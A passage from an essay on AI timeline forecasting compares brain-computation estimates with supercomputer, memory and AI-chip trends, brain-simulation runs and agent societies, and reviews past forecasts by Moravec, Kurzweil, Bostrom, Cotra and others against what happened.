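| 100 different minds of 100 terabytes | 10 petabytes | 2057 | 2077 |

If each brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, $10,000 of hardware could provide enough computing speed to run 100 agents in 2044. Memory limits don't change that date if the minds are small, or if memory improves quickly and the agents share their weights. If the minds are large and all different, memory limits delay it by 13 to 33 years.

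Even the slower column may be too optimistic, because it assumes a constant price. The release prices of Nvidia's best chips doubled every five years, so their memory per dollar has doubled only about every ten. Home machines mostly use cheaper kinds of memory, so that rate doesn't directly apply to them.

### Benchmarks that count memory

HPL makes a machine with slow memory look faster than it is, because its dense matrix lets a processor fetch a block of numbers once and use each of them many times. A companion test, High Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), uses a matrix that is nearly all zeros, so the processor does only a couple of operations with each number before it has to fetch another.

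LineShine scores 22 petaflops on HPCG, 1 per cent of its 2,198 on HPL, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). El Capitan and Frontier also score about 1 per cent of their HPL results. Japan's Fugaku, which has unusually fast memory, reaches 3.6 per cent. Its score dates from 2020 and still ranks third on HPCG, although LineShine is five times as fast on HPL. The HPCG record has risen by only 37 per cent since then, a doubling time of about 12 years.

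If the agents' program behaved like HPCG, the public supercomputer would need another 6.6 doublings to make up the factor of 100. At 2.2 years per doubling, the date for 10^21 FLOP/s would move from 2046 to about 2060, or far later at the pace of the HPCG record. Language models are mostly dense and run much more efficiently than HPCG when many copies run together, but programs that reproduce the brain's sparse wiring probably do not.

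Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, is now a more suitable measure for language models. It compares chips by how much work they can do running finished models, accounting for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s, and its unit is one GB300. Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on the kind of work AI agents do, which is ten times the advantage its 8-bit speed suggests. The same silicon has 1.9 times as much capacity per chip in a rack that links 72 chips as in a server that links eight.

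A rough calculation with Llama-405B shows how this can happen. At 8 bits per weight, the model takes up 405 of the 640 gigabytes in a server of eight H100s. That leaves room for the working memory of 14 agents, fewer than two per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s has about 20,700 gigabytes, and after loading one copy of the weights it has room for about 1,290 agents, or 18 per chip. The rack can serve ten times as many agents per chip, even without counting its faster arithmetic.

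Li's follow-up, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, applies the index to chip sales. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, which means it doubled every five and a half months, compared with nine months for 8-bit computing power. Extending the faster rate would be rash, because that year coincided with the switch to large linked racks, which buyers can make only once. The index also affects the extrapolation's starting point. The GB300s at Colossus 2 equal 278,000 H100s in FLOP/s, but about 2.75 million for running agents. If capacity doubles every nine months, a tenfold correction brings a date forward by two and a half years.

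Accounting for memory makes the estimated date later for simulations with many large, different minds, and earlier for simulations of thousands of similar agents on new data-centre hardware.

### Brain simulations already run

In 2012, IBM simulated 530 billion simple neurons with 137 trillion synapses on Sequoia, then the world's fastest supercomputer. That is about six times as many neurons as a human brain has, and close to the same number of synapses. The simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time, so one simulated second took about 26 minutes.

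Sequoia scored 16.3 petaflops on HPL. If the simulation's speed scaled with HPL score, LineShine could run it about 11 times slower than real time. Few simulations of this kind would speed up that much, since the work is mostly sending spikes between processors and looking up synapses in memory.

A Chinese team's Digital Brain came closer to a human layout, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) reports that one second of brain activity took 65 seconds to simulate when the neurons fired seven times a second on average. With more frequent firing, the simulation ran about 120 times slower than real time.

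The amount of arithmetic doesn't account for this. At seven spikes a second, 47.8 trillion synapses receive 3.3 × 10^14 spikes in a simulated second. Carlsmith's high allowance of 100 FLOPs per spike brings the total to 3.3 × 10^16 operations. If each graphics chip could do 10^13 a second, a typical 32-bit speed at the time, the whole machine would have needed about a quarter of a second. It took some 260 times as long, partly because the chips move through the simulation together and must all wait for the slowest at each step.

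The next table compares three runs. The last column shows the number of synapses divided by the slowdown, which is the size of network the machine could have run in real time if running time were proportional to size.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Times slower than real time | Synapses in real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, smaller run on a Blue Gene/Q | 65 billion | 16 trillion | 388 | 41 billion |
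| IBM on Sequoia, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1,542 | 89 billion |
| Digital Brain, 2022 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 | 740 billion |

*Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which gives the figures for the smaller IBM run, also mentions simulations of the cerebellum. One with a billion neurons, about the size of a cat's, ran in real time in 2019 on a Japanese machine called Shoubu. Since most cerebellar cells have few synapses, neuron counts are a poor way to compare these runs.

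Between Sequoia and the Digital Brain, the figure in the last column grew about eightfold in ten years, doubling every 3.3 years, the same as memory. Two runs with different neuron models can't establish a trend, and the agreement may be a coincidence. But if that rate held, a network of 100 trillion simple synapses would run in real time in about 2046, and 100 such networks would do so in the late 2060s. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s for a spiking emulation would have put the first date in 2022, when Frontier passed an exaflop.

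More recent simulations have been more detailed or larger. A 2025 simulation of the whole mouse cortex had only 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, but it modelled the electrical behaviour within each cell. It used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes, nearly all of them, and reached an estimated 7.31 petaflops, according to *CerebroSim* (2026). That is 1.7 per cent of Fugaku's HPL score and a little under half of its HPCG score, which suggests that HPCG is the better guide to a supercomputer's performance in brain emulation.

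*CerebroSim* is a whole-brain simulator that runs on LineShine with about 100 trillion synapses. Supercomputers can therefore already hold a network with as many synapses as Moravec estimated the brain has. Nobody has yet run a human-sized network in real time or faster.

Most of these large models also leave out learning. Their synapses keep the strengths they started with, so even an otherwise perfect copy of a person would behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes before its inability to form new memories showed. A society of researchers needs synapses that change, and storing the data that governs those changes takes more memory.

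### The hardware for 100 emulated people

The State of Brain Emulation Report of 2025 considers a brain emulation in which every neuron has five compartments, each governed by the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. Running it in real time takes 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, nearly all of it for the synapses. An H100's advertised speed doesn't apply here because it comes from circuits for multiplying dense matrices. Without them, the chip does 6.7 × 10^13 32-bit operations per second, so one emulation needs about 200,000 H100s.

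Better software could cut this to between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s by processing a synapse only when a spike arrives and by using 16-bit numbers. Memory then becomes the limit. The report's brain has 170 trillion synapses, and storing their strengths, their wiring and the records needed for learning takes 3 to 5 petabytes, or 18 to 29 bytes per synapse, compared with the one byte Moravec allowed.

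A 2026 estimate puts one emulated human at 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, with a central figure of 20,000. This range seems somewhat optimistic, because an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the brain's 3 to 5 petabytes of data would fill 37,500 to 62,500 of them. The lower figures are possible only if engineers can compress that data, perhaps by removing synapses that make no difference.

An emulation of this kind could run at up to about five times real time. The program advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and all the chips have to finish one step before any can start the next. At five times real time, each step must finish within 20 microseconds. With 20,000 H100s, each chip handles about 4.3 million neurons, and updating them takes 11 microseconds, which leaves 9 for the synapses and for messages between chips. At ten times real time, the whole step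 would have to take 10 microseconds, less than the neurons alone require. Spreading the neurons over more chips would help a little and cost more, but at a speed-up of 100 the step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a single message takes to cross the network.

The numbers for a society are 100 times as large:

| | One emulation | 100 emulations |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents, low estimate | 10,000 | 1 million |
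| Central estimate | 20,000 | 2 million |
| High estimate | 40,000 | 4 million |
| Rent at $2 per H100-hour, central estimate | $40,000 an hour | $4 million an hour |

Colossus 2 had 1.1 million H100-equivalents in June 2026, just enough to meet the low estimate. The Cedar Rapids site that Epoch AI expects in November 2027 would exceed the central estimate. An hour's work from one emulated person would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, depending on the speed-up, while a senior human expert costs perhaps $200 an hour.

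Past runs give reason to doubt these figures. The Digital Brain used 14,012 chips to simulate much simpler neurons and ran 65 times slower than real time. An H100 is perhaps three to seven times as fast as one of those chips, and 20,000 H100s would be 1.4 times as many chips, so the hardware would be about five to ten times as fast overall. Software would have to provide a further speedup of roughly ten times to reach real time, and fifty times to reach five times real time, even without more detailed neurons.

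### Societies of language-model agents

Groups of agents that run on language models are much closer to what Spigler had in mind, and they need far less hardware. In 2024 the company Altera ran Project Sid, which put between 10 and more than 1,000 agents into the video game Minecraft. The agents took up different jobs, voted on taxes and spread a made-up religion. They acted in real time, so the speed-up was 1. They used a commercial language model, which makes the computing hard to express in FLOP/s. Spigler had assumed that the environment would take almost no computing, but with 1,000 agents the game's server was the first part of the system that could not keep up, and some agents occasionally stopped responding.

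In 2025 AgentSociety, a simulator from Tsinghua University in Beijing, ran 30,000 agents in a model of a city faster than real time on 24 Nvidia A800 chips. Together, these chips do at most 7.5 × 10^15 operations per second, or 2.5 × 10^11 for each agent. That is less than a hundredth of Spigler's lower threshold, for a population far larger than his. The agents simulate citizens who commute, shop and chat, and they call the language model only when they have something to decide. Agents that spent all day on research would need much more computing.

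The coding test by WEKA and Nebius gives a better idea of the hardware that working agents need. Its eight chips together do about 2 × 10^16 operations per second at 16 bits and ran 512 sessions at once, so each session had about 4 × 10^13. On that basis, a machine of 10^18 FLOP/s could run about 25,000 sessions. The sessions were separate, so the agents did not form a society, and they fit Spigler's definition only if the model can compete with teams of human experts.

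Such a machine can also run fewer agents at higher speed. In tests that the industry group MLCommons published in November 2026, a rack of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips served 1,536 requests at once and produced about 32 tokens a second for each, as Nexithon Technologies reports. With only five requests, each got 161 tokens a second, five times as many, but total output fell by a factor of 60.

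## Past dates compared with what happened

The dates in many of the older forecasts have now passed. Computers mostly reached the predicted speeds within a few years of those dates, but human-level programs did not arrive with them.

### How the hardware dates turned out

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) discusses two more forecasts, one by Moravec and one by Kurzweil. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec put the brain at 10^13 operations per second, a tenth of his later figure. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. In 2001, Kurzweil calculated that a $1,000 computer would reach 2 × 10^16 operations per second in 2023. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), Schmidhuber expected some computers to match brains in raw power by 2015, but he did not say how many operations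 per second that would take.

The entries for $1,000 machines use the price-performance of Nvidia's desktop workstation, which is 2.7 × 10^10 16-bit operations per second per dollar.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 for $10 million | Before 2010 | By 2008 |
| | 10^13 for $1,000 | By 2030 | By 2026 at 16 bits |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 for $1,000 | 2020s | Four times short in 2026 at 16 bits |
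| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14, fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
| | 10^17, fastest supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 for $1,000 | 2023 | 740 times short in 2026 at 16 bits |
| Schmidhuber, 2006 | One brain, some computers | 2015 | Correct if a brain needs 3 × 10^16 or less |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10^18 for $100 million | 2019 | 2018 at 16 bits, not yet at 64 |
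| | 10^18 for $1 million | 2042 | Pending |
| Spigler, 2018 | 10^18, fastest supercomputer | 2020 | 2018 at 16 bits, 2022 at 64 |
| | 10^21, fastest supercomputer | 2040 | 2026 at 16 bits, pending at 64 |

Bostrom's forecast did best. In a postscript of October 2005, he recorded that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, and Summit passed 10^17 in June 2018. From the 1997 machine he started with to Summit, the supercomputer speed record doubled about every 15 months, halfway between the 12 and 18 months he had assumed. He also trusted Moore's law for only about fifteen years, until 2012, and the record began to grow more slowly after 2013.

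Moravec's 1998 forecast will probably come true on time, at least for neural networks. His $1,000 is worth about $2,000 today after inflation, which buys half the computing speed he predicted, with three years to go. With 4-bit numbers, hardware at that price already reaches the predicted speed. However, Moravec measured speed in instructions on a general-purpose computer. He credited Deep Blue with 3 million MIPS only while it played chess, and with a thousand MIPS for anything else. By the same rule, a graphics chip's rated speed counts only when it multiplies matrices. An ordinary desktop processor does roughly 10^12 operations per second, a hundredth of what he predicted.

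Only Kurzweil's date was clearly wrong. He expected machines 200 times as fast as Moravec did, for the same price and in the same decade. If speed doubles every two years, a $1,000 machine will reach the speed Kurzweil expected about 19 years from now.

Schmidhuber's forecast is hard to falsify because it sets no threshold. The fastest computer of 2015 reached 3.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which exceeds Moravec's and Carlsmith's figures for the brain but not Bostrom's upper bound. Schmidhuber also expected that between 2030 and 2040, single machines would approach the combined power of all human brains. Ten billion brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each would need 10^25 FLOP/s. At the growth rates used earlier, the largest AI data centre would reach that in 2047, or in 2040 if each brain needs only 10^14 FLOP/s.

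Sandberg and Bostrom's printed date of 2019 fits their trend for a budget of $100 million, so it should be judged at that budget. Summit cost about $200 million and could do 2.6 × 10^18 lower-precision operations per second, so $100 million bought enough computing power at that precision in 2018. At 64-bit precision, $100 million still buys too little, only about 3 × 10^17 operations per second even at El Capitan's price-performance. The corrected date for $1 million is 2026, and it has failed at either precision, because $1 million of AI hardware does only about 3 × 10^16 operations per second.

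The slower trend for ordinary computers has been much more accurate. For $1 million to buy 10^18 operations per second in 2042, it would need to buy about 3 × 10^15 in 2026. El Capitan provides almost exactly that much per $1 million at 64-bit precision, and AI chips provide ten times as much at 16-bit precision.

For Spigler's upper threshold, the choice of precision shifts the answer by nearly twenty years.

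### Why human-level AI did not arrive in 2005

When Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's 10^14, nobody had a program that could use it to do a person's job. Bostrom had not expected one so soon. He allowed up to another decade for AI researchers to get machines of that speed, which proved about right: in 2015, Google's first TPU came within 10% of 10^14 on a single chip, at 8 bits. He also guessed that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's learning methods well enough to copy them, but they did not. By 2008 he gave less than even odds that superintelligence would arrive by 2033.

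Moravec attributed slow progress in AI to researchers having worked for thirty years without faster computers. Between 1960 and 1990 general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold, but the typical AI program ran on about 1 MIPS throughout, because research budgets shrank as fast as computer prices. Researchers used machines costing a few million dollars in the 1960s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations soon after, and all of these ran at roughly the same speed. After 1990 the power available to them doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS in 1998, and their programs began to read print, recognise speech and drive cars across the country.

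In computer vision, the field Moravec knew best, each step up in speed had brought a new ability. A program could follow a white line with 1 MIPS, a patch of grey with 10 and a road with 100. The best programs at 1 MIPS were carefully tuned by hand, but at 100 MIPS programs that learned from examples did better. Chess fitted the pattern too. Computer companies lent their largest machines for chess because it brought publicity, and chess programs improved steadily for forty years while most of AI stood still.

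In a survey of AI's history, Schmidhuber (2006) wrote that computers had become about 1,000 times faster per euro each decade in the 1990s and 2000s, but he saw few fundamental advances in algorithms. Deep Blue, for example, beat Kasparov with a fairly standard algorithm.

The economist Robin Hanson questioned Moravec's argument as soon as it appeared. He asked why, if progress depended on the typical researcher's computer, the field should not give supercomputers to a few researchers and dismiss the rest. Moravec agreed that taking the equipment from 99 per cent of laboratories would have given the remaining ones 100 times the power, a lead of about seven years, but he thought the political fallout would have cost the field 90 per cent of its funding. The few large machines in AI laboratories were not much help either. Moravec had tried for months to run his robot software on a Connection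 Machine with 4,096 processors and never got more than 40 MIPS out of it, about as much as two ordinary workstations.

Hanson also suspected that the examples were selective. Many researchers avoided chess, vision and speech because these fields seemed to need fast computers. They chose problems they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge, where faster machines might not help. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and requires a great deal of both knowledge and computing. Language models have since strengthened Moravec's argument, because they acquire much of their knowledge by training on text, which uses computers instead of programmers' time.

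In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano compared the contributions of hardware and software to computer chess, using tests of old and new engines at different speeds. A team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing if it had modern software, or for less than a thousandth of the cost if it had modern hardware. But software mattered more for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs gain so little from extra speed that they can hardly reach it. Hardware can therefore account for most of the progress up to some level and still be useless for getting beyond it without new methods. Faster hardware alone probably would not have brought the programs of 2005 to human-level AI.

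### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the future of AI since the 1990s, thinks the estimate of the brain's computing power is of almost no use in predicting when AI will arrive. The date depends on how much computing people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a graph only for the amount of computing people have. As knowledge grows, a mind takes less computing, and AI arrives when the rising supply is enough. The brain is a single example of a mind, produced by evolution with methods very unlike an engineer's, and it doesn't show when that will happen.

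Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is about energy. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will appear as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* argues that comparing computing power is just as bad, and that it seems more reasonable only because people know how differently chips and neurons use energy but don't yet know how differently they use computation.

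He is confident about the direction of the error, and expects skilled engineers to build a mind with fewer operations per second than a brain usefully performs. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can fit only about a hundred sequential steps into a quick act of perception. It compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A chip can do a billion steps in succession, and a fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, while the reverse is not generally possible.

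Several readers replied that Yudkowsky's essay was unfair to Moravec in portraying him as predicting human-level AI in about 2010. The writer Gwern pointed out that in his 1998 essay, Moravec predicted only affordable hardware, which would let serious research begin. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, found that in his 1988 book, Moravec expected human-equivalent computing power in a personal computer within forty years, and machines that surpass people in every important way within fifty. Those dates are 2028 and 2038, so neither has passed.

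Carl Shulman defended hardware forecasts more generally. The computing power used by AI researchers has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the amount of human labour has grown by only a few, and he thinks hardware explains more of the progress. In his view, forecasters should model all the inputs but give most attention to the one that changes most. Vanessa Kosoy doubted that hardware and software could be separated in this way, and asked whether a chatbot like the 1960s program Eliza could match GPT-3 at any scale. Mark Xu answered that each method improves with more computing power only up to a point, and that researchers then find another that can use more. If so, better hardware tends to lead to better software after a delay. Kosoy pointed out that if the delay were short, human-level AI should already exist, since supercomputers had passed Moravec's figure years before.

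In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, treats the brain figure as a limit on how late AI is likely to be. He argues that if a wasteful, brute-force method would produce human-level AI with a known amount of computing, then by the time a company can afford it, somebody has probably either used it or found a cheaper way. Yudkowsky denied the premise. He expected a scaled-up GPT-3 to stop improving before it got much further. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-3 with recognisably similar methods, which favours Karnofsky on this point.

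The objection is strong against anyone who predicts the arrival of AI from hardware trends alone, but weaker against a forecaster who asks, as Spigler did, what machine a society of agents would need once somebody knows how to build them. Even for that question, a measurement from working software is better than a figure from neuroscience. The coding sessions in WEKA and Nebius's test each used about 4 × 10^13 operations per second, a twenty-fifth of Carlsmith's figure for the brain, although those agents can't do everything a person can.

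### Running an agent and training one

Every figure in Spigler's calculation is for running agents that already exist. If the agents are neural networks, somebody has to train them first. Running is measured in operations per second, but training is a one-off job measured in total operations, so a slower machine can do it by taking longer.

Ajeya Cotra's biological-anchors model, which she produced for Open Philanthropy in 2020, dates the training. Cotra asked when some project could afford to train a "transformative" AI, and she took several possible training requirements from biology. The simplest is the lifetime anchor. A person takes about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds, to grow up, so with Carlsmith's brain figure:

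10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 operations

Cotra then multiplied by about 1,000, giving 10^27, because human engineers might use computation less efficiently than the brain does. The next table shows why this matters for Spigler's thresholds, assuming that the machine runs at full speed throughout.

| Machine (FLOP/s) | Agents it can run in real time at 10^15 each | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^27 operations |
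|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10^21 | 1 million | 17 minutes | 12 days |

At the bottom of Spigler's range, a machine could run a whole society of agents but might need three decades to train the first one. Doing 10^27 training operations in three months takes about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. A machine that fast can also run about 127,000 trained agents in real time, far more than Spigler's tens to hundreds. Even if training took only 10^24 operations, the machine could run 127 agents, because fitting 30 years of experience into three months requires 127 times the speed of one brain. So if the agents learn in anything like this way, hardware for a small society will already exist when training ends, and the date of the simulation depends on when the first agent can be trained.

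Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5 per cent of the weight. At 2019 prices 10^24 operations cost about $10 million, so if that many had been enough, or even a hundred times as many, many companies could have afforded them. Neural networks also seemed to need far more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, disagreed in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*. If the brain uses a learning method that nobody has discovered, we can't infer the method's cost from the fact that no company has applied it. He also thought the factor of 1,000 counted human inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into operations on a chip. The factor might even be less than one. For example, thirty neurons might produce a steady rhythm by passing activity around in a circle, while a programmer could calculate a sine with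 one line of code. Byrnes thought it plausible that once somebody understood the method, industrial-scale systems would follow within ten years, with training costs below $10 million.

Most of Cotra's weight went to anchors that assume a brain-sized network trained by present methods. For these the calculation is roughly:

training operations = B × H × K

B is the number of operations needed for one second of the agent's experience, K is the number of examples it learns from, and H, the horizon, is the number of seconds of experience in each example. An agent learning to finish a sentence can find out almost at once whether it did well, but one learning to run a research project may have to wait weeks. With B at 10^15 and K at 10^13, a horizon of one second gives 10^28 operations and a horizon of one week gives 6 × 10^33. The uncertainty about the horizon is larger than the difference between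 Moravec's and Bostrom's brain figures.

### Cotra's model after six years

Cotra combined the anchors with forecasts of spending, hardware prices and better algorithms. This gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary in *Biological Anchors*.

Alexander returned to the model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026. He thinks it got the hard parts right, because progress since 2020 has come mostly from larger data centres and its forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close. But by 2026 most forecasts of AGI fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and Cotra's median looked about twenty years too late.

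The main error was in the growth rate of "effective compute", which forecasters define as the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. Cotra and Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model succeeded hers, expected effective compute for training to grow about 3.6-fold a year. According to figures that John Crox took from Epoch AI, it grew 10.7-fold a year, with hardware and longer training runs contributing a factor of 3.6 and algorithms a factor of 3.0. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes 5.8 years instead of 10.8. When Crox put the new rates into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

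Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30 per cent a year. She relied mostly on a study of image recognition, in which the best program of 2019 needed 44 times less computing than one from 2012 to reach the same accuracy, a halving every 16 months. She slowed this to a halving every two or three years, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a task that no machine can do yet. The adjustment was reasonable but went in the wrong direction. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where the easy gains have not run out, and that at the frontier the computing required has halved in under eight months. Cotra had acknowledged that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

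By comparison, the choice of anchor hardly mattered. Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. In Spigler's formula, too, a wrong growth rate usually causes a larger error than a wrong brain figure. Cotra's published range allowed too little for error, since it gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the current median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had suggested that this was because the model used single fixed values for some of its most important rates, and so left out the uncertainty about them.

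The faster rate of 10.7-fold a year also provides a test of the lifetime anchor. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train in 2020. At that rate, effective training compute would have reached 10^27 operations in 2024, but no transformative AI appeared that year. The lifetime figure was therefore probably too low for present methods.

David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's blog, found a deeper problem, which Alexander reported in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were roughly 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this on comparing, for example, dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons have nothing to do with AI in 2020 and would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint, that nobody has a graph of how the amount of computing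 a mind requires changes as knowledge improves.

Yudkowsky was partly right, according to Alexander's review. He expected a new approach to AI to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant, but no such approach had appeared by early 2026. He was right that 2050 was too late, mainly because the existing approach advanced faster than Cotra assumed.

### Forecasts that do without the brain

Some forecasters now start from what AI systems do at work. The AI Futures Project originally based its model on METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, measured by the time a human would need. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that they wanted something better because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to an AI that can replace a company's programmers, and people disagree about whether the trend will steepen.

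They came to prefer "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They subtract one from the uplift, estimate how fast the remainder doubles, and extrapolate to the level at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. For an invented example, suppose engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the extra 0.5 doubles every four months. After a year, the extra 0.5 has grown to 4, so engineers work five times as fast.

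In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues sharply changed their dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) in response to a related estimate from METR. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The forecasters took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, they all now expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI researchers so good that it would choose them over the best human team working without AI.

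This evidence bears more directly on the forecast than a count of synapses does. But the speed-up is an estimate for one company, and the share due to AI is a guess. At the low end of METR's range, AI would have sped up research by only about a quarter, which would support a date of 2027 much less strongly.

### When the agents change the growth rate

Forecasters who measure uplift are looking for the feedback that Spigler and Hutter described, in which AI researchers speed up the research that produces faster AI. Hutter concluded that if this feedback argument is valid, Moore's law implies its own breakdown, through an enormous acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect.

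Spigler's dates for a home workstation have this problem. They begin in 2055, fifteen years after his latest date for the supercomputer. He defined the society of agents running on that supercomputer by its ability to improve computers. If it did improve them, a home workstation would reach the threshold well before 2055. Both date ranges can therefore be right only if nobody runs the simulation or if it doesn't work.

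Kurzweil expected human-equivalent AI in the 2020s and then decades more of steady exponential growth. In about 2004, Yudkowsky asked him why the graph would stay the same once AIs were thinking thousands of times faster than people. Kurzweil answered that Moore's law would stay on track because of their faster research. He had a point, because the steady doubling has depended on growing effort. Bostrom noted in 1998 that chip companies spent $20 billion to $30 billion a year on research, that the figure had been rising, and that progress could slow if it levelled off. AI researchers might at first only offset the growing difficulty of the work, but a thousandfold increase in thinking speed would be unlikely to offset it exactly.

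Construction times would hold the acceleration back, since a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build no matter how quickly its chips are designed. People could also choose to stop. Hutter considered unwillingness the most likely obstacle to a singularity, though not a very likely one.

The growth rate could also change before anyone builds a complete society of agents. If AI made chip research 1.7 times as productive, the factor Lifland and colleagues infer for AI research, and hardware improved in proportion, a two-year doubling time would shrink to about 14 months. Home hardware costing $10,000 would then reach 10^18 operations per second in about 2040 instead of 2050.
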